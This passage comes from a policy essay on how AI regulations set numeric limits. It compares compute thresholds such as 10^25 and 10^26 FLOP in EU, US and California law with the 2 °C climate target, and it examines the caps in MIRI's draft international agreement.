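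Numbers also limit officials' discretion. Under a broad principle, a regulator may treat one company more harshly than another because of bias or political pressure. A fixed cap leaves less room for this, though officials still choose what to count and whom to inspect. The cap also prevents them from correcting the rule's mistakes. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would prohibit some harmless models and permit a dangerous one that needed less compute. A competent and honest regulator could fix both errors if the law allowed it, so the case for a number is stronger where people trust the regulator less.

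Stating a number also lets opponents work out what a proposal would rule out. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would have made training DeepSeek-R1 illegal, but nobody can calculate what "preventing dangerous AI" would prohibit. Advocates may prefer the vaguer phrase because it keeps more people in a coalition. But legislators who vote for it have not agreed to give up anything in particular, and their disagreement will return when an agency has to apply the law.

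A precise number can also mislead readers, who may take 10^25 FLOP for a measured boundary between safe and dangerous models. Publishing the range behind the figure helps, but reporters will often repeat only the number. Figures also go out of date faster than principles. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute cap permits increasingly capable models. A principle such as a duty to keep risk acceptable covers new methods without an amendment. The usual remedy for an outdated figure is a clause that allows updates, but each update gives the parties a chance to renegotiate the agreement.

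A number can also distract from the principle behind it. A critic who shows that nothing special happens at exactly 10^25 FLOP may seem to have refuted the case for any limit. Leaving the number out does not solve this problem, because critics can then call the proposal vague and ask what it would prohibit. A proposer who can explain the number can more easily return the debate to the danger than one who has to admit the details are still missing.

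Finally, parties who disagree about the best limit may still settle on a round number that everyone knows, because it helps each side predict what the others will accept. Climate diplomats have relied on such a number for years.

### The 2 °C climate target

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 committed governments to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, but it didn't specify how much interference was dangerous. The best-known limit, 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, became prominent in the early 1990s, when several international scientific panels suggested it, according to National Geographic. Governments took it up in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and in later United Nations decisions.

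In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues wrote that policymakers had reached the 2 °C target as a compromise between what seemed achievable and what seemed tolerable. No scientific assessment had clearly justified 2 °C as a safe limit, they wrote, although many people believe that scientists identified it as one. Harm does grow quickly with warming. Very hot days become about six times as common at 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times as common at 2 °C. But there is no evidence of a boundary at 2 °C between safe and dangerous warming.

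The 2 °C target had a weak justification for its value, but Knutti and colleagues gave good reasons for choosing temperature as the quantity to limit. People have measured it well for more than a century, it rises roughly in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, and it is easy to communicate. Sea level would make a poorer target because it would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures had stabilised.

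In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel urged governments to drop the 2 °C warming target. Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?* summarises their two political objections. They argued that staying below 2 °C would require "heroic assumptions" about global cooperation and unproven technology, and that the number does not correspond to a specific amount of emissions that a particular government could be asked to cut. Kennel added, in their university's press release *Ditch the 2C warming goal* (2014), that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to". He and Victor wanted governments to use several indicators, including some more closely tied to emissions.

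The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, rejected their case. He argued that, for practical reasons, governments needed to agree on a single indicator, and the climate writer Joe Romm warned that more indicators would give people more to argue about. Victor replied in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) that central banks and trade negotiators manage with many indicators. He thought 2 °C spread because activists wanted a simple "tote board" number that would make governments stop dawdling, and he admitted he would have done the same in their place. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) continued the dispute about the science in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, maintaining that the 2015 Paris Agreement, with its goal of 1.5 to 2 °C, reflected the latest understanding of the risks.

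Knutti and colleagues concluded that the 2 °C target was useful for anchoring discussions but had not brought about the necessary cuts in emissions. This was a judgement, since nobody can observe what governments would have done without the target. Kennel's complaint suggests one reason the target did not produce those cuts. Global temperature depends on all countries' combined emissions, so measuring it cannot show which country broke its promise.

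The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer pointed out that alternatives to a temperature target, such as a limit on the concentration of carbon dioxide, have an uncertain relation to harm, whereas temperature has an uncertain relation to emissions. Drafters of AI rules face a similar choice between a risk ceiling, which addresses the harm directly, and a compute cap, which a company can measure and control. The climate case therefore supports using a shared figure to reach agreement, but it gives less reason to expect compliance unless each party also has a figure it controls.

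### The bar on state AI laws

A duration can also be a bargaining term. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a version that cut the period to five years and exempted some laws, including certain protections for children. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A 2026 draft set the period at three years.

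Supporters had argued that Congress needed time to write a national law, so they could have based the duration on an estimate of how long that would take. Negotiators halved the period in June 2025 to win votes, although nothing that month had halved the time Congress would need. The provision still failed, because many opponents objected to overriding state laws for any length of time.

The bar would have restrained regulators, not AI developers, but the same thing can happen to a pause. Its length is easy to bargain over because a number of months is easy to halve. An advocate who asks for two years in the hope of getting one has a tactical reason for the figure, and would lose credibility after the compromise if they had also claimed that safety requires two years. If the work does take two years, the proposer should explain what would remain unfinished after one, since a one-year pause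 might provide almost none of the protection while still imposing half of the burden.

### Experiments on precise numbers

Psychologists have studied how opening figures influence negotiations, mostly over prices. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final outcome. That is a large effect for psychology, but it was weaker among experienced negotiators and people with more information.

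Precise figures seem to influence people's judgments more than round ones. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, asked people to estimate the true cost of a television from its retail price. Their estimates moved further from a price of $5,000 than from $4,988 or $5,012. Mason, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Precise Offers Are Potent Anchors*, found that negotiators made counteroffers closer to a precise first offer than to a round one, partly because they assumed that someone who made a precise offer was better informed.

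Too much precision can backfire with experts. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments in which 1,320 amateurs and professionals negotiated over property, jewellery, cars and jobs. The more precise the opening figure, the more it influenced the amateurs. This was true of the professionals only up to a point, after which they took the extra digits as a sign of incompetence. High precision no longer backfired when the person making the offer gave a convincing rationale for the figure.

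It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI policy. A buyer and a seller usually bargain over one price, and both gain from a deal. Legislators trade many terms at once, consult experts and lobbyists, and may prefer no law to a compromise. The experiments also measured concessions on price and did not test whether a precise limit makes a warning about catastrophe more believable. Most figures in AI proposals are round. A cap of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP might look better researched to the public than 10^24, but specialists would want to know where the 3.7 came from. The finding about rationales is the most useful here, because it gives a drafter a practical reason to publish the derivation along with the number.

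### Alternatives to a figure

Campaigners can call for a ban without choosing an end date by stating a condition for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Unlike a date, the condition follows from the reason for the ban, so the ban continues if safety research takes longer than expected.

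Without numbers, the statement has no clear test for whether its condition has been met. A "broad consensus" that superintelligence would be safe could mean 70 percent of scientists or 95 percent, and the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or in which countries the public must agree. Governments could therefore claim or deny that the condition had been met, depending on whether they wanted to resume development. An enforceable version would probably need numbers, such as the share of votes required on a named scientific panel. It would also need to specify which systems fall under the ban, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act tries to do with a compute figure.

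MIRI's research agenda of May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, favours building the legal and technical means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI, with no fixed end date. Under an open-ended halt, companies cannot just stockpile chips and wait for the deadline, and anyone who wants to resume has to make the case for it. But such a halt loses the support of people who would accept a delay but fear losing the benefits of AI for good. A proposal that leaves out the duration also still needs other figures. When MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement later in 2025, they included a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

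A range would show uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, but it is difficult to enforce. If a law prohibited training "above 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP", developers would treat 10^26 as the limit, and a regulator who punished a run of 10^25 would face a strong legal challenge. Ranges work better as goals. Knutti and colleagues argued that limiting warming to 1.5 °C or to 2 °C called for very similar decisions at the time, so governments could begin before choosing between them. Under a compute cap, however, a developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP needs to know now whether it is legal. The range belongs in the explanation accompanying the law, unless the drafter turns the ends of the range into separate rules, with reporting duties at the lower figure and a ban at the higher one.

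Legislators can also delegate the figure to an agency. Schuett and colleagues distinguish three levels for specifying a requirement: legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. They would give the task to people with the expertise, incentives that match the public interest and the ability to update the requirement quickly. For a compute cap, these criteria often favour an agency over a legislature, which may take years to amend a law. The incentive criterion counts against industry-dominated standards bodies, because their members would be setting their own limit.

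Delegating the number to an agency gives up some democratic control, and the agency may be slow or be influenced by the companies it regulates. Delegation also lets legislators claim credit for a strict law while leaving the unpopular choice to someone else. Legislators can reduce these problems by writing into the statute its purpose, the acceptable level of risk, and a starting figure that applies until the agency replaces it. Companies would then gain nothing by delaying the agency's decision, unless they expected it to choose a stricter figure.

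## Setting a threshold that triggers duties

Governments have more experience with trigger thresholds than with any other figure in AI proposals. The US government, the European Union and California have all adopted one since 2023, so drafters can compare their reasons with what developers built afterwards. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) set out five decisions for a drafter: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable quantity those models share, at what value the risk begins, and what developers above that value must do.

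The choice of duties affects the other four decisions. If developers only have to send in a report, a crude measure is good enough, because a mistake has minor consequences. Heim and Koessler argue that expensive duties call for a more accurate measure or a higher threshold.

### Choosing a proxy

Suppose a drafter worries about general-purpose models that could help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Testing for those abilities would track the danger more closely than counting operations. But nobody can test a model before it exists, small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result, and a developer can choose tests on which its model looks harmless. A direct estimate of the risk would be better still if anyone could make a reliable one. Users are easy to count, but only after the model is released.

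Training compute is more practical to use as a threshold than direct measures of danger, but less accurate. A developer has to plan it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's code, and cutting it usually makes the model less capable. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms. Its connection to danger is indirect. Scaling laws describe a regular relationship between training compute and how accurately a model predicts its data. Better prediction tends to increase capability, and greater capability tends to increase risk, but neither relationship is exact.

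Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would test their models, and the results would determine which safety measures they need. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but Lennart Heim is an author of both works, so they are not independent. European law on online platforms is similar. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has to assess the risks it creates. The regulator can use the number of users to decide where to look first, though it does not show that a platform is harmful.

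### How governments chose 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute to notify the government, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The order doesn't explain the figure, but the context suggests it was meant to be above the training compute of models then in use. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Several experts had already proposed thresholds above existing models. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, suggested 10^27 in testimony to the Senate, and his colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26. The government never published its reasons for choosing 10^26 over 10^27.

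The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, again without explanation. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about one-hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. That ratio would suggest a threshold of 10^24, ten times the order's figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU published more of its reasoning. The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros at the time. In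 an earlier explanation, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the Commission said that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough.

These reasons describe the target without deriving the value, but one can check the value against it. In the data Kumar and Manning use, developers had released 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, 4 above 10^25 and none above 10^26. Among powers of ten, only 10^25 separated a small leading group from the rest. That is a reasonable justification for choosing 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26, though 8 × 10^24 might have worked just as well. It is not clear that the negotiators reasoned this way. Pistillo and colleagues, citing press reports, note that the negotiators might have lowered the figure from an earlier one above 10^26.

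A developer can rebut the EU's presumption with evidence. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that showing how the developer has reduced the risks is not enough by itself. The threshold can also miss a capable model, so the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on other criteria, which include test results, the number of users and access to tools.

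The EU uses a lower threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose at all, and so which developers must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is derived from a recital in the AI Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as general if developers trained them on a large amount of data. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10^23 FLOP as the typical training compute for a model of that size on a large dataset.

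A common approximation makes it possible to check this. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text:

- 6 × 10^9 parameters × 20 billion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP
- 6 × 10^9 parameters × 1.7 trillion tokens ≈ 10^22 FLOP
- 6 × 10^9 parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The first line uses a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute, about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more data, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Training a model with a billion parameters can therefore take anywhere from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose the top of that range. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission based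 the final figure on eight reference models. That is more evidence than the other governments published, but the calculation starts from a billion parameters, a figure the Act does not explain.

California Senator Scott Wiener used 10^26 as the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill, and defended it in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (September 2024), he argued that developers had already tested the models below that level and that the evidence showed they could not cause critical harm. This is a reason not to set the threshold lower. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same figure. Developers above 10^26 must publish information about each new model and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual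 revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law includes no justification for either number. By April 2025, two publicly available models were above 10^26, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning, so Wiener's original reason no longer fully applied when the legislature adopted the figure again.

### How well compute has tracked capability

Critics attacked these figures as soon as governments adopted them. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 were the size of model needed to cure cancer. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre replied in the same ABC News report that the thresholds miss some of what regulators want to catch, but that this is a poor argument for doing nothing.

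Cohere, which trains language models and has an interest in lighter regulation, objects that AI regulators lack the kind of evidence about compute that doctors have about birth weight. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight because they have good evidence of how weight affects a baby's health. Better data, new training methods and new designs can make a model more capable without more operations. Cohere points to Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 model with only 8 billion.

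That comparison exaggerates the problem, because it uses parameters and the laws set their thresholds in operations. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion, so the approximation above gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for the Llama model. The better model was 22 times smaller but used only about 5 times less compute. That difference is still enough to put the weaker model above a threshold and the better one below it.

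Later evidence has strengthened the critics' case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the model before it, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP on the earlier trend. OpenAI had found that a small amount of extra compute in post-training could replace a large amount in the main run. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who once spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on the main run and the same $2 million on post-training, which would cut training compute about ninefold.

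This affected the two main thresholds differently. Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 is about 6 × 10^25, so most of the best models were above the European threshold and below the American and Californian one. Compute still distinguished leading models from the many small ones, but it could not be used to rank the leaders. A threshold set just above the best existing models depends on such a ranking, because it works only if the next dangerous model uses more compute than they did. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, which would make the higher threshold more useful.

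GPT-5 also shows why a law has to specify which operations to count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, since later adjustments usually added about 1 percent to its compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 percent of the main run's compute to 100 percent in eight months, and a regulator who ignored it would miss half of the total. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last much longer than a year. The AI Act avoids this problem by counting all the compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including what they use to generate synthetic training data.

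Training thresholds don't count the compute used when people run a model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough compute during use. Those figures are illustrative, and Ord points out that the gains level off. Someone who ran a model like GPT-4 with 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it well.

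Adding the computation used to run a model after training to the total would remove one of the main advantages of compute as a proxy. A developer knows before training how many operations it will take, but not how long customers will run the model on their hardest problems. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

A drafter can allow for some of these improvements by setting the threshold lower. Pistillo and colleagues report that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If a dangerous capability would require 10^26 FLOP without those techniques, the threshold should lie between 10^26 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^24 and 10^26 ÷ 5 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European figure falls within that range, though the EU did not give this as a reason. The calculation depends on how much compute a dangerous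 capability would require without the techniques, which nobody knows.

### How many models each value catches

Lowering a threshold also adds work. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning projected how many models will have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with all the compute available for AI and combined two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, so the average is (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for release in 2027 and 2028.

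Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 percent of training compute, and they assumed this pattern would continue. They let the largest model's share vary between 5 and 50 percent and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold, with the range that contains 90 percent of the results in brackets. The counts are cumulative.

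| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The effect of a tenfold change depends on the year. At the end of 2025, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 reduces the median count from 45 to 7. By the end of 2028 it only halves the count, from 165 to 81, because by then developers train most of their large models well above both thresholds. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore matters less each year, while the choice between 10^26 and 10^27 matters more.

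A regulator can also base the threshold on how many models its staff can review. If they can review about 20 new models in 2028, a threshold near 10^27 would be suitable based on the medians, since 17 new models (27 − 10) would cross it that year. The number would be 34 at 10^26 and 48 at 10^25. Staff capacity is a legitimate reason for a figure as long as the regulator presents it as such, because a figure chosen this way doesn't indicate which models are dangerous.

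Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts fell within their ranges. This was a weak test because they had used data from those same years to build it. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 and the real count was 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. Their database includes only notable models, which makes the medians too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. Some of the models they count are outside European or American law, for example because the developer released them only in China.

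The largest uncertainty is perhaps how developers divide their compute. Kumar and Manning start with 40 percent for training, whereas another forecast they cite starts with 90 percent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. If companies keep improving their models in ways that need less training compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, fewer models will cross the higher thresholds than the table suggests.

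A relative threshold would keep the workload steadier. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model can fall below the threshold just because a competitor has trained a bigger one, even though it is no safer than before.

### Thresholds based on the company

Some drafters consider the developer's size as well as the model's. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. As chips become cheaper, more universities and start-ups will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a revenue test will spare them the expensive paperwork. Revenue is also easy to verify because accountants already audit it.

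A rule for companies with large research budgets would have handled GPT-5 better than a rule based on training compute, because it would have kept covering OpenAI whatever the size of any single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annual spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its final training run became smaller.

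SB 53's strictest duties, which cover risk management, apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A company that earns $2 billion a year and trains its best model with 6 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from them because it is below the compute threshold. A company that has raised $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would also be exempt if it had no product to sell and therefore no revenue. Requiring a second condition means that a rule catches fewer harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones.

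If the law said "or", it would cover both companies, but also every supermarket chain with revenue over $500 million. To exclude the supermarkets, it would have to count only revenue from AI, as Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 does. Under that proposal, a company can meet a research spending test instead of the revenue test, so the company with no product would be covered if it spent its money quickly enough. Developers below the compute threshold would still not be covered.

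Company thresholds also miss the spread of capabilities to people outside large companies. Epoch AI found that models that run on a personal computer match the best models' capabilities within about a year. A small company that adapts such a model for cyberattacks would fall below every threshold. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may one day develop models that pose a catastrophic risk, and that this may require new legislation. California has chosen to accept that risk for now to avoid burdening small firms. The $500 million figure determines how much risk the state accepts, so the legislature should have explained the number.

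### How much justification a trigger needs

The cost of a mistake determines how carefully a drafter has to justify the figure. In the projection for the end of 2026, 77 models are above 10^25 FLOP and 24 are above 10^26, so the lower threshold covers 53 more. Suppose that reporting and testing cost $2 million per model, that a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in damage if nobody noticed the danger, and that testing would prevent half of that damage. The break-even formula from the discussion of risk estimates gives:

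- total cost of the duties: 53 × $2 million = $106 million
- expected damage prevented if the group includes a dangerous model: 0.5 × $100 billion = $50 billion
- break-even probability: 0.106 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.2 percent

The lower threshold is worth having if there is more than about one chance in 500 that the additional 53 models include a dangerous one. Suppose instead that models above the threshold were banned, that each banned model would have been worth $1 billion to society, and that the ban would prevent all of the damage. The break-even probability would then be $53 billion ÷ $100 billion = 53 percent. All of these amounts are invented, but the two results differ by a factor of about 250, and they would still be far apart if the assumptions changed a lot.

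So a drafter who wants only reports and tests can justify a threshold without knowing where danger begins. The drafter needs to identify the models that regulators should know about, show that compute identifies most of them, count how many models the threshold would cover, and explain why a figure ten times higher or lower would work less well. The EU came close to doing this for 10^25. The Biden administration published none of this for 10^26, and California published little more. The limited duties also answer Horowitz's objection. If a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could cure cancer, Biden's order would have required its developer to send the government some information, and the developer could still have trained it.

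A threshold needs a stronger justification when it triggers heavier duties. In the EU, developers of models above 10^25 FLOP have to reduce systemic risks and protect their models from theft, in addition to reporting and testing. Heim and Koessler would use test results to determine how much of this each developer has to do. A threshold also doesn't need to be as accurate if regulators can correct its errors. The EU can exempt a harmless model above its threshold and designate a dangerous one below it. California's law allows neither, so its figure needs to be more accurate.

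SB 1047 and SB 53 seem to illustrate how the duties attached to a threshold affect whether it becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, under which crossing the 10^26 threshold would have brought demanding safety obligations. A year later he signed SB 53, under which crossing the same threshold brought mainly disclosure duties. But the comparison is imperfect, because his veto message also criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, and SB 53 focuses on them too.

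A justification for triggering duties at a given figure does not also justify a ban at that figure. The EU's reasons for 10^25 are good enough for asking developers to test their models, but they barely support prohibiting those models, as Casar's House bill would.

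## Setting a cap above which training is banned

Regulators can correct for a badly placed trigger threshold during the testing and reporting it sets off. If a harmless model crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe, its developer tests it, files some reports and releases it a little later. A compute cap bans the training itself, so there is no later step at which to correct a mistake. If the cap is too low, developers never train some useful and harmless models, and nobody learns that they would have been harmless. If it is too high, a company can legally build the system that legislators feared.

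If a cap is too low, governments can raise it later. A cap that is too high is harder to correct, because it could let someone train a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running. As Scher and colleagues point out, governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive inspections. Lowering the cap would be too late if the system were already beyond human control.

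Anyone who proposes a cap has to show both that training above it is dangerous enough to ban and that training below it is safe enough to allow.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 contains several limits and gives a reason for each. They describe the numbers as their best estimates and ask readers to treat them "only as guesses". They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

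The main prohibition is set at 10^24 FLOP for three reasons. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a cap that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. The cap is slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also leaves a buffer, because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

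Scher and colleagues expect danger to begin somewhere above 10^24 FLOP and set the cap lower to leave a margin, but they do not say how large the margin should be. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the gap between the cap and DeepSeek-V3 equals one year of progress, and the gap between the cap and the largest models of 2025, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP, equals a little over four. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, partly to keep the margin from shrinking.

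The 10^23 FLOP limit applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running copies they have already downloaded, but they can try to stop large modifications. The limit would prevent modifications like DeepSeek's R1, which the company made by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. These figures are rounded, but they put the extra training at up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit.

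Monitoring begins at the lowest figure, 10^22 FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. Monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also let officials see whether algorithms were improving despite the restrictions on research.

A related rule requires any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. They assume that each chip runs at half of its peak speed in an 8-bit number format, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

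- 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole set
- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^23 FLOP would take 73 days
- 10^24 FLOP would take about two years

The arithmetic is right, and the assumed speed is on the cautious side for a regulator. At the slower rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s used earlier for large runs, the week becomes 18 days and the two years become five. The draft also counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower their count by using less precise numbers.

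The 16-chip rule supports the main cap better than it supports the limit on further training. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the main cap, and few people would run an illegal project for that long on chips that will soon be obsolete. But the same chips would reach the limit on further training in 73 days, which is practical. The draft also limits the chips' combined memory, which would make it hard to retrain the largest models but not the smaller ones. Ten unmonitored sets of 16 chips would also reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they could train together over the internet. The draft forbids this, but inspectors might not notice it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models.

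The word "monitoring" also understates what happens at 10^22 FLOP. The developer would have to hand over all its training code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Either side could refuse. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could need two governments' consent for a week of training on hardware it could buy itself. That burden is closer to a ban than to a reporting duty, and it is weakly justified by saying that hobbyists would not reach the figure by accident.

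Scher and colleagues reduce the harm from a cap that is too low by allowing exceptions. The agreement's technical body could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, but a developer would have to ask first. Under the draft, any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A developer cannot rebut this presumption with evidence about the model, as it can the EU's.

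### Where the thousandfold spread comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four of them leave the figure open because they deal with how to verify an agreement rather than what it should prohibit. Aaron Scher co-wrote one of these four and later helped draft the agreement with the 10^24 cap. The table shows the figures in the other four proposals.

| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring begins | Prohibition begins |
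|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

Al Ramiah and colleagues are less committed to the 10^25 in the second row than it appears. They mention it as an example from other regulatory proposals, where crossing it leads to "higher scrutiny", and do not derive it themselves. They focus on how to enforce a limit, for example with chips that stop working after a set number of operations, and would have an expert panel revise the limit itself. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. The real disagreement is therefore between 10^24 and 10^27.

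Proposed caps can differ even if their supporters agree about where danger begins. Someone who thinks it begins at 10^27 FLOP could still support MIRI's cap of 10^24. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then in a little over six years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 10^27 is today. A fixed cap meant to remain safe for that long would need the whole factor of 1,000 as a margin.

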